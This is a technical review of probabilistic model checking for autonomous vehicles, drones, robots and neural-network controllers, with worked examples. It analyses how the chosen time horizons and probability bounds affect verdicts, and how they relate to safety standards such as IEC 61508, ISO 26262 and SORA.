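Engineers can also verify or build a controller inside a model of its surroundings, such as a village road network or a stretch of motorway. Such studies cover simulated cars, neural networks and software that monitors a machine while it runs. Many of their safety properties have either a probability bound or a horizon, but not both.

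### A car playing against its surroundings

*Synthesis for Multi-Objective Stochastic Games* (Chen, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2013) models a car driving through an English village as a stochastic game between the car and its environment. It uses road maps of Charlton-on-Otmoor and Islip, and takes its hazards from the 2007 DARPA Urban Challenge, a competition for driverless cars.

On each road, chance determines which hazards are possible: a pedestrian, a traffic jam, an obstacle, or two of these. The environment picks one, and the car picks a reaction. When the hazard is a pedestrian, the probability of an accident is 0.01 if the car brakes, 0.03 if it changes lane and 0.04 if it honks. The other reactions have accident probabilities of 0.01 or 0.02.

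Whatever the environment did, the controller had to get the car to its final road with probability at least 0.7, avoid accidents with probability at least 0.7, and keep the expected total quality of the roads it used at 6 or more. The accident requirement, P≥0.7 [G ¬accident], has a probability bound but no time horizon, because the car's exposure to accidents ends with the trip.

The accident requirement adds very little to the first one. An accident ends the trip, so a car that reaches its final road has had no accident on the way, and only the risk on the final road separates the two probabilities. The accident requirement would also be inadequate on its own, because a traffic violation, such as changing lane on a single-lane road, ends the trip but does not count as an accident in the model. A car could therefore meet the requirement by breaking the rules at the first hazard.

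The probabilities are for a prototype and do not describe real traffic. A hand calculation gives a probability of about 0.008 that a car that always reacts in the safest way has an accident on a 100-metre road. Over 10 kilometres of such roads, the probability would be 0.57.

The result also depends on how the map divides the roads, because a car in the model meets at most one hazard on each road. A single 1-kilometre road has an accident probability of 0.014, while the same kilometre divided into ten 100-metre roads has a combined probability of 0.08, nearly six times as high.

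### An assistant for a simulated driver

*Correct-by-Construction Advanced Driver Assistance Systems based on a Cognitive Architecture* (Eiras, Lahijanian and Kwiatkowska, 2019) models a human driver on a two-lane highway using ACT-R, a psychological framework that represents abilities such as memory and perception along with their limits. The simulated driver judges the distance to the car ahead with random error, and is more likely to overtake when the time gap is short.

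The road is 500 metres long. In the main scenario, the driver starts at 25 metres per second, 50 metres behind a car that travels at a constant 15 metres per second. The collision property, F crash, has no horizon and no bound. PRISM computed a crash probability of 0.489 for the driver alone.

The team then added an assistant, which turned the Markov chain into an MDP. The assistant can suggest that the driver change lane, stay in lane or slow down, and can make small corrections to the steering and acceleration. Drivers follow suggestions only some of the time. For example, if a driver would change lane with probability 0.3 and follows half of all suggestions, a suggestion to change lane raises that probability to 0.65. The policy that minimises the crash probability reduces it to 0.242.

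Neither figure is believable as a real crash risk, since a driver who met this situation ten times would crash at least once with probability 0.999 without the assistant and 0.94 with it. Eiras and colleagues wrote that real data should be used to validate the results and the assumptions about drivers. The comparison is more reliable, because the assistant also lowered every quartile of crash probability across 100 randomly chosen scenarios. But the policy is given the driver's exact probabilities, which a real assistant would have to estimate for each driver.

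The second property is a success property, (¬crash) U (end of road ∧ t≤21), where t is the model's clock in seconds. The time limit is a condition on that clock, as in one of the drone queries. At the speeds of the main scenario, a driver covers the road in 20 seconds without slowing down, or in about 30 seconds if the slower car stays in front. A driver who follows the slower car safely to the end without overtaking therefore fails the property.

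Eiras (2018), in *To Err is Human*, an Oxford thesis on the same system, aimed to optimise safety and journey time together so that the assistant would not always slow down instead of overtaking. An example of the notation in the 2019 paper requires the probability of coming too close to another car to be below 0.001, but none of the published case studies tests such a limit.

### Neural networks and the length of the horizon

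Reinforcement learning trains a controller, often a neural network, by rewarding it for good results. The network's inputs may include continuous quantities such as speed and distance, which have infinitely many possible values, so a model checker cannot check them one by one.

In *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Edoardo Bacci and David Parker computed upper bounds on the probability that a neural network controller fails within a fixed number of steps. Their method divides the possible states into boxes. For each box, it finds every action the network could choose from states in that box and every box the system could enter next. The model leaves the choice among these possibilities open, and the model checker computes the worst case. The true failure probability from any state in the starting box cannot exceed the computed maximum.

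An illustrative cruise controller shows why this upper bound loosens as the horizon grows. A car follows another at a distance of 22 metres. At each step, the gap shrinks by 1 metre with probability 0.1 and otherwise stays the same, so a collision takes 22 shrinkages. Suppose the model divides the gap into boxes 5 metres wide, so that the car starts in the box from 20 to 25 metres. The model does not record where in the box the car is, so it has to allow for the car being near the lower edge, where losing 1 metre takes it into the next box down. The same applies in every box, so five shrinkages are enough for a collision in the model.

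| Horizon | True collision probability | Upper bound, 5-metre boxes | Upper bound, 2-metre boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | 0 | 0.0016 | 0 |
| 20 steps | 0 | 0.043 | below 0.000001 |
| 50 steps | below 0.000001 | 0.57 | 0.0032 |

The error accumulates because the model loses a little information at every step. Narrower boxes reduce the error, but there are more of them. If the state consists of the gap and the speeds of both cars, halving the width of the boxes in each dimension gives eight times as many. A loose upper bound is still valid, but it can lead to a safe controller being rejected. With a limit of 0.01 over 50 steps, the cruise controller would pass with 2-metre boxes and fail with 5-metre ones.

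Bacci and Parker extended the method in *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) to networks that choose actions at random, with probabilities that depend on the state. Within one box, the probability of braking might range from 0.7 to 0.8, so the model becomes an interval MDP like those used for perception errors. The method tightens the results by splitting boxes only where needed. The test problems included adaptive cruise control.

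### Policies written by language models

Two studies from 2026 use a model checker to test controllers written by large language models. In *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking*, Gross (2026) had two language models write the weights of small neural networks without training. The environments are small and have a finite number of states, so boxes are not needed. The tool queries the network in every reachable state and builds the resulting Markov chain, and Storm computes the probability.

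None of the properties has a time limit. In one environment, a taxi on a grid of five by five squares has to complete two jobs, and the safety requirement is

P≥1 [¬(passenger ∧ fuel<4) U jobs_done=2]

which forbids carrying a passenger with less than 4 units of fuel until both jobs are done. In practice, the threshold was 0.0001 below 1 to allow for numerical error. A taxi that wandered around for a thousand steps, refuelling as necessary, and then finished both jobs would pass.

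All six attempts produced a policy that met the requirement. In one of them, an intermediate repair raised the share of states where the network chose an optimal action from 37.9% to 98.4%, but the repaired network met the requirement with probability 0 because of errors in the remaining 1.6% of states. As with the taxiing aircraft, average accuracy was a poor guide to safety. One round of feedback from the model checker fixed the network.

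Gross also gave a third job to six networks written for two jobs, all of which had completed two jobs with probability 1. Four completed the third job with probability 1, and the other two with probability 0. Checking the original property could not have revealed this difference, because the property covers nothing after the second job.

In *Reusable LLM-Based Plans with Probabilistic Guarantees for Self-Adaptive Systems*, Arya, Mora and colleagues (2026) used language models to write short lists of rules for a robot on a grid. The robot visits three goals in order while another object patrols part of the map. Each move goes to the intended square with probability 0.7 and slips to each side with probability 0.15. The robot must reach each goal with probability at least 0.8 and avoid the moving object on the way to each goal with probability at least 0.7.

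These properties also have no time limit. The collision requirement allows the robot to collide with probability up to 0.3 on each of the three legs of the journey. Together, these limits guarantee only that the probability of a collision somewhere on the journey is at most 0.9. If each leg were exactly at its limit and the legs were independent, that probability would be 0.66.

The system rechecks the rules on every new map before the robot starts. In one example, a stored rule list reaches a probability of 0.793, below the required 0.8, so the language model writes a new list, which reaches 0.822. Lists written by one of the language models passed on about 90% of the new maps. Checking a stored list took a median of 2.7 seconds, compared with 808 seconds to generate a new one. Arya and colleagues note that the guarantees hold only relative to the model of each map.

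A second test, based on the game Pac-Man, does have a time limit, but it is a model deadline. The probability of being caught by a ghost must be at most 0.56 whatever the game's length, which makes the test harder to pass for longer games. The rule lists came from games of 14 to 18 steps. The best lists passed at 20 steps, with a worst-case probability of 0.559, but no controller passed at any greater length tested. At 50 steps, even a perfect controller would have a probability of about 0.551.

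### Shields that block risky actions

A shield applies model checking while a controller is learning or operating. Before each action, it looks up the probability that the action leads to harm within the next few steps, and blocks the action if that probability is too high. The controller can choose any action that is not blocked. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2020) introduced this probabilistic form and tested it on Pac-Man and on service robots. The learning programs needed far fewer training episodes with a shield.

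A fixed limit can leave the controller with no permitted action, since every action may exceed it in a dangerous situation. The shield can avoid this by comparing each action with the safest one available. Suppose that driving on has a risk of 0.02 over the next few steps, slowing down 0.004 and stopping 0.001. A shield that allows up to five times the lowest risk permits slowing down and stopping. It would permit the same two actions if all three risks were ten times higher and slowing down had a risk of 0.04, so it does not keep the risk below any fixed value.

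The risk that a shield calculates for an action also depends on how the controller is assumed to behave afterwards. If the calculation assumes the safest possible behaviour, it can underestimate the risk. Suppose each fast step adds 0.002 to a robot's crash risk, each slow step adds 0.0005, and the shield's limit is 0.007 over the next ten steps. One fast step followed by nine slow ones has a risk of about 0.0065, so the shield allows the fast step. It repeats this calculation at every step, so the robot may go fast all the time, with a risk of about 0.02 over ten steps, nearly three times the limit.

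### Monitors for what the machine cannot see

A shield needs the current state as input, whereas a runtime monitor estimates the current risk from incomplete observations and can warn an operator or hand over to a safer controller. For example, the risk of a collision in the next ten seconds might be 0.001 if the driver ahead is attentive and 0.05 if the driver is distracted. If one driver in ten is distracted, the initial estimate is 0.0059. Suppose distracted drivers brake late with probability 0.6 and attentive ones with probability 0.1. If the car ahead then brakes late, the probability that its driver is distracted rises to 0.4, and the estimated risk rises to about 0.021.

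This calculation is harder when the model is an MDP, because the environment's choices are unknown. Each possible sequence of choices gives a different estimate, and the monitor has to find the worst one. In *Runtime Monitors for Markov Decision Processes* (2021), Junges, Torfah and Seshia showed that the number of estimates to track can grow exponentially with the number of observations. They gave a practical algorithm that avoids tracking these estimates by computing the probability of reaching a dangerous state given the monitor's observations.

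The monitor's estimate depends on the model. If the model leaves out drivers who brake late because of ice, the monitor will attribute their late braking to distraction and may underestimate the danger.

### A ship outside its intended conditions

An autonomous machine's operational design domain (ODD) is the stated range of conditions it is designed for. *Formally Guaranteed Control Adaptation for ODD-Resilient Autonomous Systems* (Vázquez, Imrie and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to adapt a controller when conditions go beyond that range. Its model, like the warehouse vehicle's, is a Markov chain of situations. The example is a simplified autonomous ship among two types of crewed vessel, and each situation records how many of each type are nearby and how soon a collision could occur.

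Both of the ship's requirements are complete bounded safety properties. Over the next 50 situations, the probability that the ship ever has too little time left to avoid a collision must be below 0.99, and the probability of a near-catastrophic collision must be below 0.95. These limits are very permissive. If the risk were constant, a ship with a 5.8% chance of a near-catastrophic collision in every situation would meet the second one. The paper does not state how long a situation lasts, so the horizon cannot be converted to minutes.

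While the ship is running, the system updates the probabilities and checks both properties again from the current state. If either fails, the system finds the state from which the violation is worst and makes it absorbing, to represent an emergency stop. It does this for up to four states. Vázquez and colleagues tested 20 variants with random disturbances to the model, and the system restored both properties in 14 of them. In some of the published variants, the worst failure had a probability above 0.9999 before the change.

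The system picks the most dangerous situation, and the absorbing state builds in the strong assumption that a ship that stops there faces no further risk. A real ship that stops among other vessels can still drift, or another vessel can hit it, so the safer result may partly reflect this missing risk. A more careful model would give the stopped ship its own collision probability, at least until the other vessels have passed.

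### Risk per window and risk per drive

Shields and monitors calculate risk a short way ahead, then repeat the calculation. The ship's system does the same with a window of 50 situations. Keeping the risk in each window below a limit does not guarantee that the risk of a whole trip stays below that limit.

A monitor that keeps the probability of a crash within the next 10 seconds at or below 0.001 can still allow a crash probability of about 0.30 over an hour. An hour contains 360 windows of 10 seconds, so if the risk stays at the limit throughout, the probability of a crash during the hour is 1 − 0.999³⁶⁰.

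| Length of drive | Windows of 10 seconds | Largest crash probability that the window limit allows |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 1 | 0.001 |
| 10 minutes | 60 | 0.058 |
| 1 hour | 360 | 0.30 |
| 10 hours | 3,600 | 0.97 |

Repeating the check every tenth of a second does not change these figures, because a constant risk satisfies the limit at every moment. Watson and colleagues used the same formula for consecutive lighting scenarios. The true probability may be far lower, since most of a drive is usually much safer than its worst moments, but an engineer who knows only that the monitor never raised an alarm cannot rule out a probability of 0.30. Guaranteeing at most 0.01 per hour with this formula would require a limit of about 0.000028 for each window.

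A short window can also miss a danger. A car at 30 metres per second that brakes at 7 metres per second squared needs about 64 metres to stop. If a fixed obstacle is 60 metres ahead and the car cannot steer around it, a collision is already certain. With a window of one second, the car covers at most 30 metres, so the computed risk is 0 and a shield would allow any action. By the time the obstacle is within the window, no action can prevent the collision. The window has to be at least as long as the machine needs to reach a safe state, which is more than four seconds for this car.

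Minimising the risk in each window can increase the risk over the whole mission. The two-speed delivery robot is safer at the slow speed over 10 steps but safer at the fast speed over a whole delivery. A shield that allowed only the action with the lowest risk over the next 10 steps would keep the robot at the slow speed, making the risk per delivery about a third higher than at the fast speed.

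## How the time horizons were chosen

A modeller who sets a time limit has to choose the period over which to count the risk and whether to put the limit in the formula or in the model. Most of the studies have a sound reason for including or omitting a limit, but few give a reason for the length they chose.

Some models have no time limit because the task ends by itself. *Towards Integrating Formal Verification of Autonomous Robots with Battery Prognostics* (Zhao, Osborne and colleagues, 2019) models a drone that inspects 36 offshore wind turbines and returns to base to recharge. The mission ends when the drone has inspected every turbine or its battery is empty. In *Random Walker*, a case study by RoboStar, the University of York group behind RoboChart, a robot such as a vacuum cleaner wanders at random over a grid, and PRISM computes the probability that it visits every square before its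 battery runs out. The robot in the group's *Internal Mail Delivery Robot* carries post between offices and may run out of power on the way.

| Study | Horizon | Unit | Where the limit is | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, search drone | 900 and 500 | seconds | model | mission limit, values unexplained |
| Webster and colleagues, handover robot | 100 | seconds | model | the robot gives up, value unexplained |
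| Adam and colleagues, farm robot | 20 | clock ticks | model | one move between rows, with a result for each tick |
| Watson and colleagues, taxiing aircraft | 20 per scenario | steps | model | one stretch of steady lighting |
| Păsăreanu and colleagues, taxiing aircraft | several, including 4 and 30 | control steps | model | a curve, and computing time for the value 4 |
| RoboStar, random walker | 100 | moves | model | battery capacity |
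| RoboStar, random walker | 10,000 | transitions | formula | computing time |
| Morse and colleagues, home robot | 20 | steps | formula | one of ten deadlines tried in a design search |
| Aljazzar and colleagues, airbag | 1, 5 and 10 | hours | formula | none |
| Ghadhab and colleagues, vehicle guidance | 10,000 and 1 | hours | formula | vehicle lifetime, and a typical drive from ISO 26262 |
| Proma and colleagues, warehouse vehicle | 9 | transitions | formula | none apparent |
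| Vázquez and colleagues, ship | 50 | situations | formula | none apparent |
| Cleaveland and colleagues, braking car | none | | neither | the car stops or collides |
| Chen and colleagues, village car | none | | neither | the trip ends |
| Zhao and colleagues, wind-farm drone | none | | neither | the mission ends |
| RoboStar, mail robot | none | | neither | none |

### Reasons for a limit

The best-supported horizons come from a physical event that ends the danger. For example, Kölbl and Leue allowed a car in emergency mode 10 seconds to reach a safe place, a figure that can be checked by timing the manoeuvre on a test track. A result over such a horizon covers one encounter, so converting it into a risk per hour also requires knowing how often such encounters happen.

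A mission or battery limit is equally sound if the machine actually stops there. A designer can also choose the random walker's battery capacity. By varying it, RoboStar found that the robot covers a four-by-four grid with probability above 0.99 if the battery lasts more than 130 moves. A six-by-six grid needs about 400 moves, and a 30-by-30 grid needs about 30,000.

A lifetime is a suitable time horizon for hardware that wears out or rarely fails. At an average of 40 kilometres per hour, a car would cover 400,000 kilometres in the 10,000 hours that Ghadhab and colleagues used, which is a long life for a private car.

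Some researchers plotted a curve instead of choosing a single time horizon. Hoffmann and colleagues plotted the probability that the search drone succeeds by each deadline. The probability starts to rise only after a certain time, because the drone has to search part of the arena before it can find all the objects. Readers can use whichever horizon on the curve suits them. For a step-bounded formula, the curve takes almost no extra computation, since calculating the result for 100 steps also produces the results for 1 to 99 steps. If the time limit is built into the model, each point may need a new model.

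The mail robot model has neither a limit nor a natural end, so with a battery of 20 units, the computed probability that the robot eventually gets stuck is 1. Each move away from the charging station uses one unit, so the probability is 0 for any horizon shorter than 20 moves. RoboStar also computed the expected number of moves before the battery runs out: 14.1 for a battery of 8 units and 31.7 for one of 20. Expected time can therefore be used to compare designs that all fail eventually, but it does not show how likely an early failure is.

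### Limits set by computing time

For the random walker on a grid of four by four squares, with a battery of 100 moves, the original query was

P=? [F visits=M*N]

where M and N are the grid's width and height, so the query gives the probability that the robot visits all 16 squares. The formula has no horizon. PRISM took 23 minutes to build a model with 40,901,958 states and a further 8.7 hours to compute the answer, 0.97456.

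The model is this large because it records which squares the robot has visited. Sixteen squares can be visited or unvisited in 65,536 combinations, and the model also stores the robot's position and the number of moves so far. Together these give over 100 million combinations, though the robot cannot reach most of them. Each extra square doubles the number of visited-square combinations, so exact checking soon becomes infeasible.

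RoboStar then changed the formula to

P=? [F<=10000 visits=M*N]

and estimated the result from 1,000 simulated runs. This took 30 seconds and gave 0.974. With 1,000 runs, the 99% confidence interval is about 0.013 on either side, so agreement to three decimal places is partly luck.

The time saving came from the simulation, because an exact check of the bounded formula would still need all 41 million states and up to 10,000 rounds of calculation over them. The horizon guarantees that every simulated run ends.

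The horizon of 10,000 is measured in transitions of the generated model, and each move of the robot takes several transitions. On the small grid, 10,000 transitions seem to be enough for all 100 moves. Raising the horizon from 10,000 to 50,000 changed the results slightly on a 10 by 10 grid and more on a 12 by 12 grid. For the 30 by 30 grid, RoboStar compared horizons of 200,000 and 1,000,000 transitions and found very similar results.

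That comparison is a good test of a horizon chosen for convenience. If a horizon five times longer gives almost the same answer, the original probably covers nearly the whole run. When the horizon is too short, simulation counts unfinished runs as failures to cover the grid, which underestimates the robot's performance. In a query about crashes, a short horizon would make the robot look safer than it is, because a run cut off before its crash counts as safe.

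### Steps and seconds

A 900-second horizon is 900 steps of one second or 90 steps of ten seconds. The probabilities must also change with the step length. In the search-drone model of Ireland and colleagues, the rotor-fault probability of 0.00018 per second becomes 1 − (1 − 0.00018)ᵗ for an action that lasts t seconds, which is about 0.0018 for ten seconds.

The table shows the probability that a drone has a rotor fault during a 900-second flight, calculated correctly in two ways and then with two easy mistakes.

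| Step length | Fault probability per step | Steps counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 0.00018 | 900 | 0.150 |
| 10 seconds | 0.0018 | 90 | 0.150 |
| 10 seconds | 0.00018 (not converted) | 90 | 0.016 |
| 10 seconds | 0.0018 | 900 (not converted) | 0.80 |

Both mistakes leave a formula that looks reasonable, and PRISM cannot detect them because it has no information about how long a step lasts.

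Many models also have steps of unequal length. In the handover model, the clock counts tenths of a second. The five actions before the robot starts reading its sensors take 26 seconds in total, while five sensor readings take half a second. A horizon of 1,000 steps would therefore not correspond to 100 seconds, which is a good reason to put the time limit in the model's clock, as Webster and colleagues did.

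The taxiing model of Păsăreanu and colleagues uses five transitions for each control step: checking the picture, estimating the position, estimating the heading, choosing an action and moving the aircraft. With its counter set to 30, the model covers 29 moves, whereas the formula F≤30 would cover only six because it counts individual transitions.

It would also make the comparison between the aircraft with and without a guard unfair, because each picture the guard rejects takes an extra transition. The unguarded aircraft would always have time for six moves, but the guarded one would have time for six only if the guard accepted the first six pictures, which has a probability of 0.821⁶, or 0.31. The guarded aircraft would look safer partly because it had moved less.

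Hours can also be ambiguous. In the basic case for the wind-farm drone, the expected mission takes about 4,700 minutes and includes 43 recharges of around 90 minutes each. The drone is therefore charging for over 3,800 minutes and working for fewer than 900. Multiplying a failure rate per flying hour by the whole mission time would overstate the risk by a factor of more than five.

### From a rate per hour to a probability

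ISO 26262's strictest limit on dangerous hardware failures is 10⁻⁸ per hour, which corresponds to a probability of 10⁻⁸ over a one-hour drive and about 10⁻⁴ over 10,000 hours. An engineer who changes the time horizon therefore has to change the probability bound too. Otherwise, a system that fails with probability 10⁻⁴ in its first hour would pass if checked against the 10,000-hour bound, although its risk in that hour is 10,000 times the limit.

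Multiplying a fault rate by a time gives a good approximation of the fault probability only when the result is small. The search drone's rotor-fault rate of 0.00018 per second, multiplied by a two-hour flight, gives 1.3, which is impossible for a probability. The correct value is 1 − (1 − 0.00018)⁷²⁰⁰, or 0.73.

The conversion also requires a constant failure rate, which systems with backup parts do not have. Suppose a car has two computers that are never repaired, each failing at a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour, and the car loses control only when both have failed. The probability that both fail in the first hour is 10⁻¹⁰. Multiplying by 10,000 gives 10⁻⁶ for the 10,000-hour lifetime, but the true value is (1 − e^−0.1)², or about 0.009, roughly 9,000 times higher.

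The first-hour figure is correct for a new car but badly misleading for an old one in which one computer may already have failed. A one-hour horizon gives a fair result only if the model starts with the parts in a realistic condition, or if the car tests both computers before each drive and won't start when one is broken.

### Failures that happen after the horizon

A policy that minimises risk within a short horizon may postpone a failure instead of preventing it. Suppose an underwater robot has a worn seal. If it surfaces through a busy shipping lane, a ship destroys it with probability 0.01, and otherwise it is safe from then on. If it stays down, the seal fails with probability 0.0005 per minute.

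Staying down for the next ten minutes carries a 0.005 risk of loss, half the risk of surfacing. A model checker that minimises the probability of loss within ten minutes therefore selects staying down. With a horizon of 21 minutes or more, surfacing at once is safer.

If the robot recalculates every minute with the same ten-minute horizon, it never surfaces, because staying down always looks better for the next ten minutes. Although each calculation is correct, the probability that the robot has been lost after ten hours is 0.26.

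One remedy is to count the risk that remains when the horizon ends. If the robot stays down for ten minutes and still has to surface, its total risk is 0.015, so surfacing immediately is better. Another remedy is to require the robot to reach a safe state within the horizon and count anything else as failure. Lengthening the horizon also works here, but the engineer needs to know roughly how long the robot can put off the danger.

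This effect could occur in the driver-assistance study by Eiras and colleagues. The modelled road ends after 500 metres, so an assistant that keeps the driver behind a slower car until then avoids the risk of overtaking. A real driver might overtake a kilometre later, and the model would not count a crash there.

### When the choice affected the result

Some pass/fail results depended on the horizon. In some checks, the airbag design with one microcontroller met its strictest limit over 1 hour of driving but not over 5 or 10. The best controllers in Arya and colleagues' Pac-Man test passed at 20 steps, but none passed in the longer games.

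In other cases the horizon had little effect. The search drone almost never reached its 900-second limit. Ghadhab and colleagues studied a design with full and safety paths on three computers, and letting the car drive with reduced function for 100 hours instead of one would add only about 0.000004 to a failure probability of 0.010.

The whole mission can matter even when its flights are much alike, as with the wind-farm drone, whose battery loses some capacity at every recharge. In one failed mission that Zhao and colleagues traced, the battery could hold 12.8 ampere-hours when new but only 12.2 after 22 recharges. The wind then rose, and the drone reached its base with 0.5 ampere-hours left, too little to land. In the model, the drone would have landed safely without the loss of capacity, so a check of only the first flight would have missed this failure.

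## Where the probability bounds came from

Like the horizon, the probability bound can decide whether a system passes, so its source matters as much as the computed probability. The table lists each study's bound, where it came from and whether the study reached a verdict.

| Study | Bound | Source of the bound | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aljazzar and colleagues, airbag | unintended firing at most 10⁻⁸ per hour (ASIL D) | draft of ISO 26262 | one design failed some checks, the other passed |
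| Ghadhab and colleagues, vehicle guidance | 10⁻⁸ per hour (ASIL D) | ISO 26262 | none |
| Kölbl and Leue, automated driving | ASIL D, no number applied | ISO 26262 | none |
| Proma and colleagues, warehouse vehicle | none, though the paper cites SIL 2 | IEC 61508 | none |
| Webster and colleagues, handover robot | success at least 0.95 (factory) or 0.60 (laboratory) | the team's own figures for each setting | met 0.60, missed 0.95 |
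| Morse and colleagues, home robot | arrival in time at least 0.9 | illustration | designs kept or dropped |
| Watson and colleagues, taxiing aircraft | failure at most 0.05 or 0.01 | illustration | a set of acceptable starting positions |
| Steurer and colleagues, delivery drone | GPS failure below 0.001 | no reason given | passed |
| Chen and colleagues, village car | no accident, at least 0.7 | no reason apparent | controller built to meet it |
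| Arya and colleagues, grid robot | collision at most 0.3 per leg | no reason apparent | pass or fail for each rule list |
| Vázquez and colleagues, ship | near-catastrophic collision below 0.95 | no reason apparent | restored in 14 of 20 variants |
| Eiras and colleagues, driver assistant | none | comparison with the unassisted driver | none |
| Giaquinta and colleagues, search drone | none | comparison with the earlier controller | none |
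| Hoffmann, Păsăreanu, Adam and their colleagues | none | quantitative query only | none |

### Standards, estimates and round numbers

Four of these studies cite a safety standard, but only the airbag team checked its computed probabilities against the standard's figure. That team had real failure rates from its supplier. Ghadhab et al. and Kölbl and Leue had only assumed rates, so it was reasonable for them not to judge whether their results met the standard.

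The handover robot's two figures look like estimates of what users in a factory and in a laboratory would tolerate. An advantage of such estimates is that they are easy to question, because people in the factory can be asked. The right figure also depends on whether it applies to one handover or to the whole task. If the robot hands over each of a table's four legs, a success rate of 0.95 per handover means that all four succeed only 81% of the time, so a worker who cares about finished tables might want a higher rate.

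The round figures of Morse and colleagues and Watson and colleagues work well as illustrations. The village car's 0.7 and the ship's 0.95 are harder to interpret, since nobody would license a car that has an accident on three trips in ten. These numbers serve to test the software. So does the limit of 0.56 in Arya and colleagues' Pac-Man test, which shows whether a controller comes close to the best the game allows. None of the three is a guide to what level of safety people should accept.

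A comparison needs no absolute number, but it inherits the baseline's faults. The driver assistant halved a crash probability of 0.489, but the remaining risk would still be intolerable on a real road. Shields that judge each action only against the safest one available have the same weakness. Comparison works better when the baseline is a well-documented activity that the public already accepts, such as crewed aviation. European drone rules take this approach.

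### What IEC 61508 counts

IEC 61508, the International Electrotechnical Commission's general standard for electronic safety systems, grades safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL), from 1 to 4. A safety function is a single protective task, such as stopping a vehicle when a person steps in front of it. The ranges below appear in Engineers Ireland's overview, *Safety integrity levels*.

| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Probability of failure per demand |
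|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 0.01 to 0.1 |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 0.001 to 0.01 |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 0.0001 to 0.001 |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 0.00001 to 0.0001 |

A demand is an occasion when a function has to act. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) uses the per-demand column for functions that act at most once a year, and the hourly column for functions that act more often or run continuously.

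Engineers derive the per-demand figure from the demand rate and the tolerable rate of the hazard. Omron's *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level Is Determined?* describes this method and reprints the IEC's explanations. Suppose a factory needs an emergency stop once every two years and will accept one injury in 1,000 years from its failure. The stop may then fail on at most 0.001/0.5, or 0.002, of demands, which is SIL 2. If the factory needed the stop only once in 20 years, the same tolerable injury rate would allow a less reliable stop, with a limit of 0.02, which is SIL 1.

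Citing IEC 61508 does not determine a probability bound. According to Omron's *How do the requirements of IEC 61508 change*, the standard does not specify what safety integrity level a particular application needs. To choose a level, someone first has to decide how much harm is tolerable.

### What ISO 26262 counts

For cars, ISO 26262 sets targets for how often random hardware failures may violate a safety goal, such as "the airbag does not fire without a crash". Texas Instruments (2020) lists these targets as at most 10⁻⁷ failures per hour for ASIL B and C and at most 10⁻⁸ for ASIL D.

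*Calculating Probability Metric for Random Hardware Failures (PMHF)* (2018), a technical paper for automotive engineers, explains that the newer version of the standard sets this target for the average probability of failure per hour over the item's operational lifetime, a measure that reliability engineers had not commonly used. Averaging has a large effect on designs with backup parts. For the car with two computers that are never repaired, the probability of failure in the first hour is 10⁻¹⁰, a hundredth of the ASIL D limit, but the lifetime probability of 0.009 averages to 9 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, ninety times the limit.

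The target also doesn't cover errors by parts that work as designed, as Kölbl and Leue noted. The scope of BSI's *Road vehicles functional safety product development at the hardware level* excludes the nominal performance of electronic systems, so the target sets no limit on a crash probability derived from a camera's ordinary misreadings, such as the 0.66 for Cleaveland and colleagues' braking car.

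### What the drone targets count

In Europe, operators of riskier drone flights carry out a specific operations risk assessment (SORA). The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) publishes the method, and EASA's *Acceptable Means of Compliance and Guidance Material to Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2025) contains three target levels of safety:

| Harm | Limit per flight hour |
|---|---|
| Death of an uninvolved person on the ground | 10⁻⁶ |
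| Mid-air collision, where pilots mostly keep themselves apart | 10⁻⁷ |
| Mid-air collision, where air traffic control mostly keeps aircraft apart | 10⁻⁹ |

SORA sets these values so that drones put third parties at no greater risk than crewed aviation does, on the view that the public already accepts that risk. The ground target counts deaths, partly because they rarely go unreported. It excludes people who take part in the operation.

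Most crashes kill nobody, so the drone may fail far more often than once in a million hours. SORA assigns each operation a specific assurance and integrity level (SAIL) from I to VI, unrelated to the similarly named SIL and ASIL grades. At higher levels, the operator must lose control less often. One respondent to an EASA consultation estimated about 1,000 losses of control for each death at SAIL III. At that ratio, a target of 10⁻⁶ deaths per hour allows 10⁻³ losses of control per hour.

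A modeller can use these intermediate limits directly. For most levels of containment, SORA asks that the probability of a drone leaving its permitted airspace be below 10⁻³ per flight hour, and for the strictest level below 10⁻⁴. In a continuous-time model with time in hours, the first limit corresponds almost exactly to the bounded safety property P<0.001 [F≤1 outside]. The designer may instead argue qualitatively that no single failure of a specified likelihood could cause the drone to leave that airspace.

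Design-stage models can be far from these rates. For example, Ireland and colleagues assumed that their search drone had a 1% chance of a rotor fault per minute, or 0.6 faults per hour. If each fault caused a loss of control, the drone would lose control at 600 times the rate for SAIL III.

Limits per flight hour do not restrict the number of flights, so expected deaths can rise with traffic. If a city's drones flew a million hours a year and exactly met the ground target, the city could expect one death a year, or ten with ten times the traffic.

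### Converting the warehouse vehicle's probability

The warehouse vehicle study cites SIL 2 in its safety requirements (misprinting the standard's number as 61058) to support a demand for confidence in the distance that the vehicle keeps from obstacles. The requirements themselves contain no probability. The vehicle must keep a minimum distance from objects, with enough room to stop even if the two approach each other at full speed, and it must slow down in doorways.

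In the model, the vehicle fails with probability 0.01 per transition in its emptiest situation. This can't be compared with the per-demand range for SIL 2, whose upper end is also 0.01, because a transition is not a demand and the vehicle has no person, robot or obstacle nearby to stop for. The hourly range applies instead, because people cross a warehouse vehicle's path far more than once a year.

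The reader needs the length of a transition to convert the figure, but the paper does not give it. The table is based on the assumption that staff restart the vehicle after every failure.

| Assumed length of a transition | Failures per hour | Ratio to the top of the SIL 2 range |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 36 | 36 million |
| 1 minute | 0.6 | 600,000 |
| 1 hour | 0.01 | 10,000 |

For 0.01 per transition to meet the hourly limit of 10⁻⁶, a transition would have to last 10,000 hours, or about 14 months.

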